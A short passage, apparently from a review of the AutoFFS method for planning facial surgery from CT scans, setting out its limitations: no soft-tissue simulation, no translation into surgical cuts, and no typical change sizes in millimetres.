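The precautions in AutoFFS make it likely that the deformations contain real anatomical information, but they do not justify operating from them. A stronger test would use classifiers trained on CT scans of different patients, and would have surgeons judge whether each change is possible and patients say whether they want it. Friedrich and colleagues plan to collect a large CT dataset from several hospitals. They have yet to simulate the skin and other soft tissue over the new bone, or to turn a deformation into a set of cuts. They also do not give a typical size for the changes in millimetres, although Lacey and colleagues note that differences of millimetres affect the outcome of this surgery.
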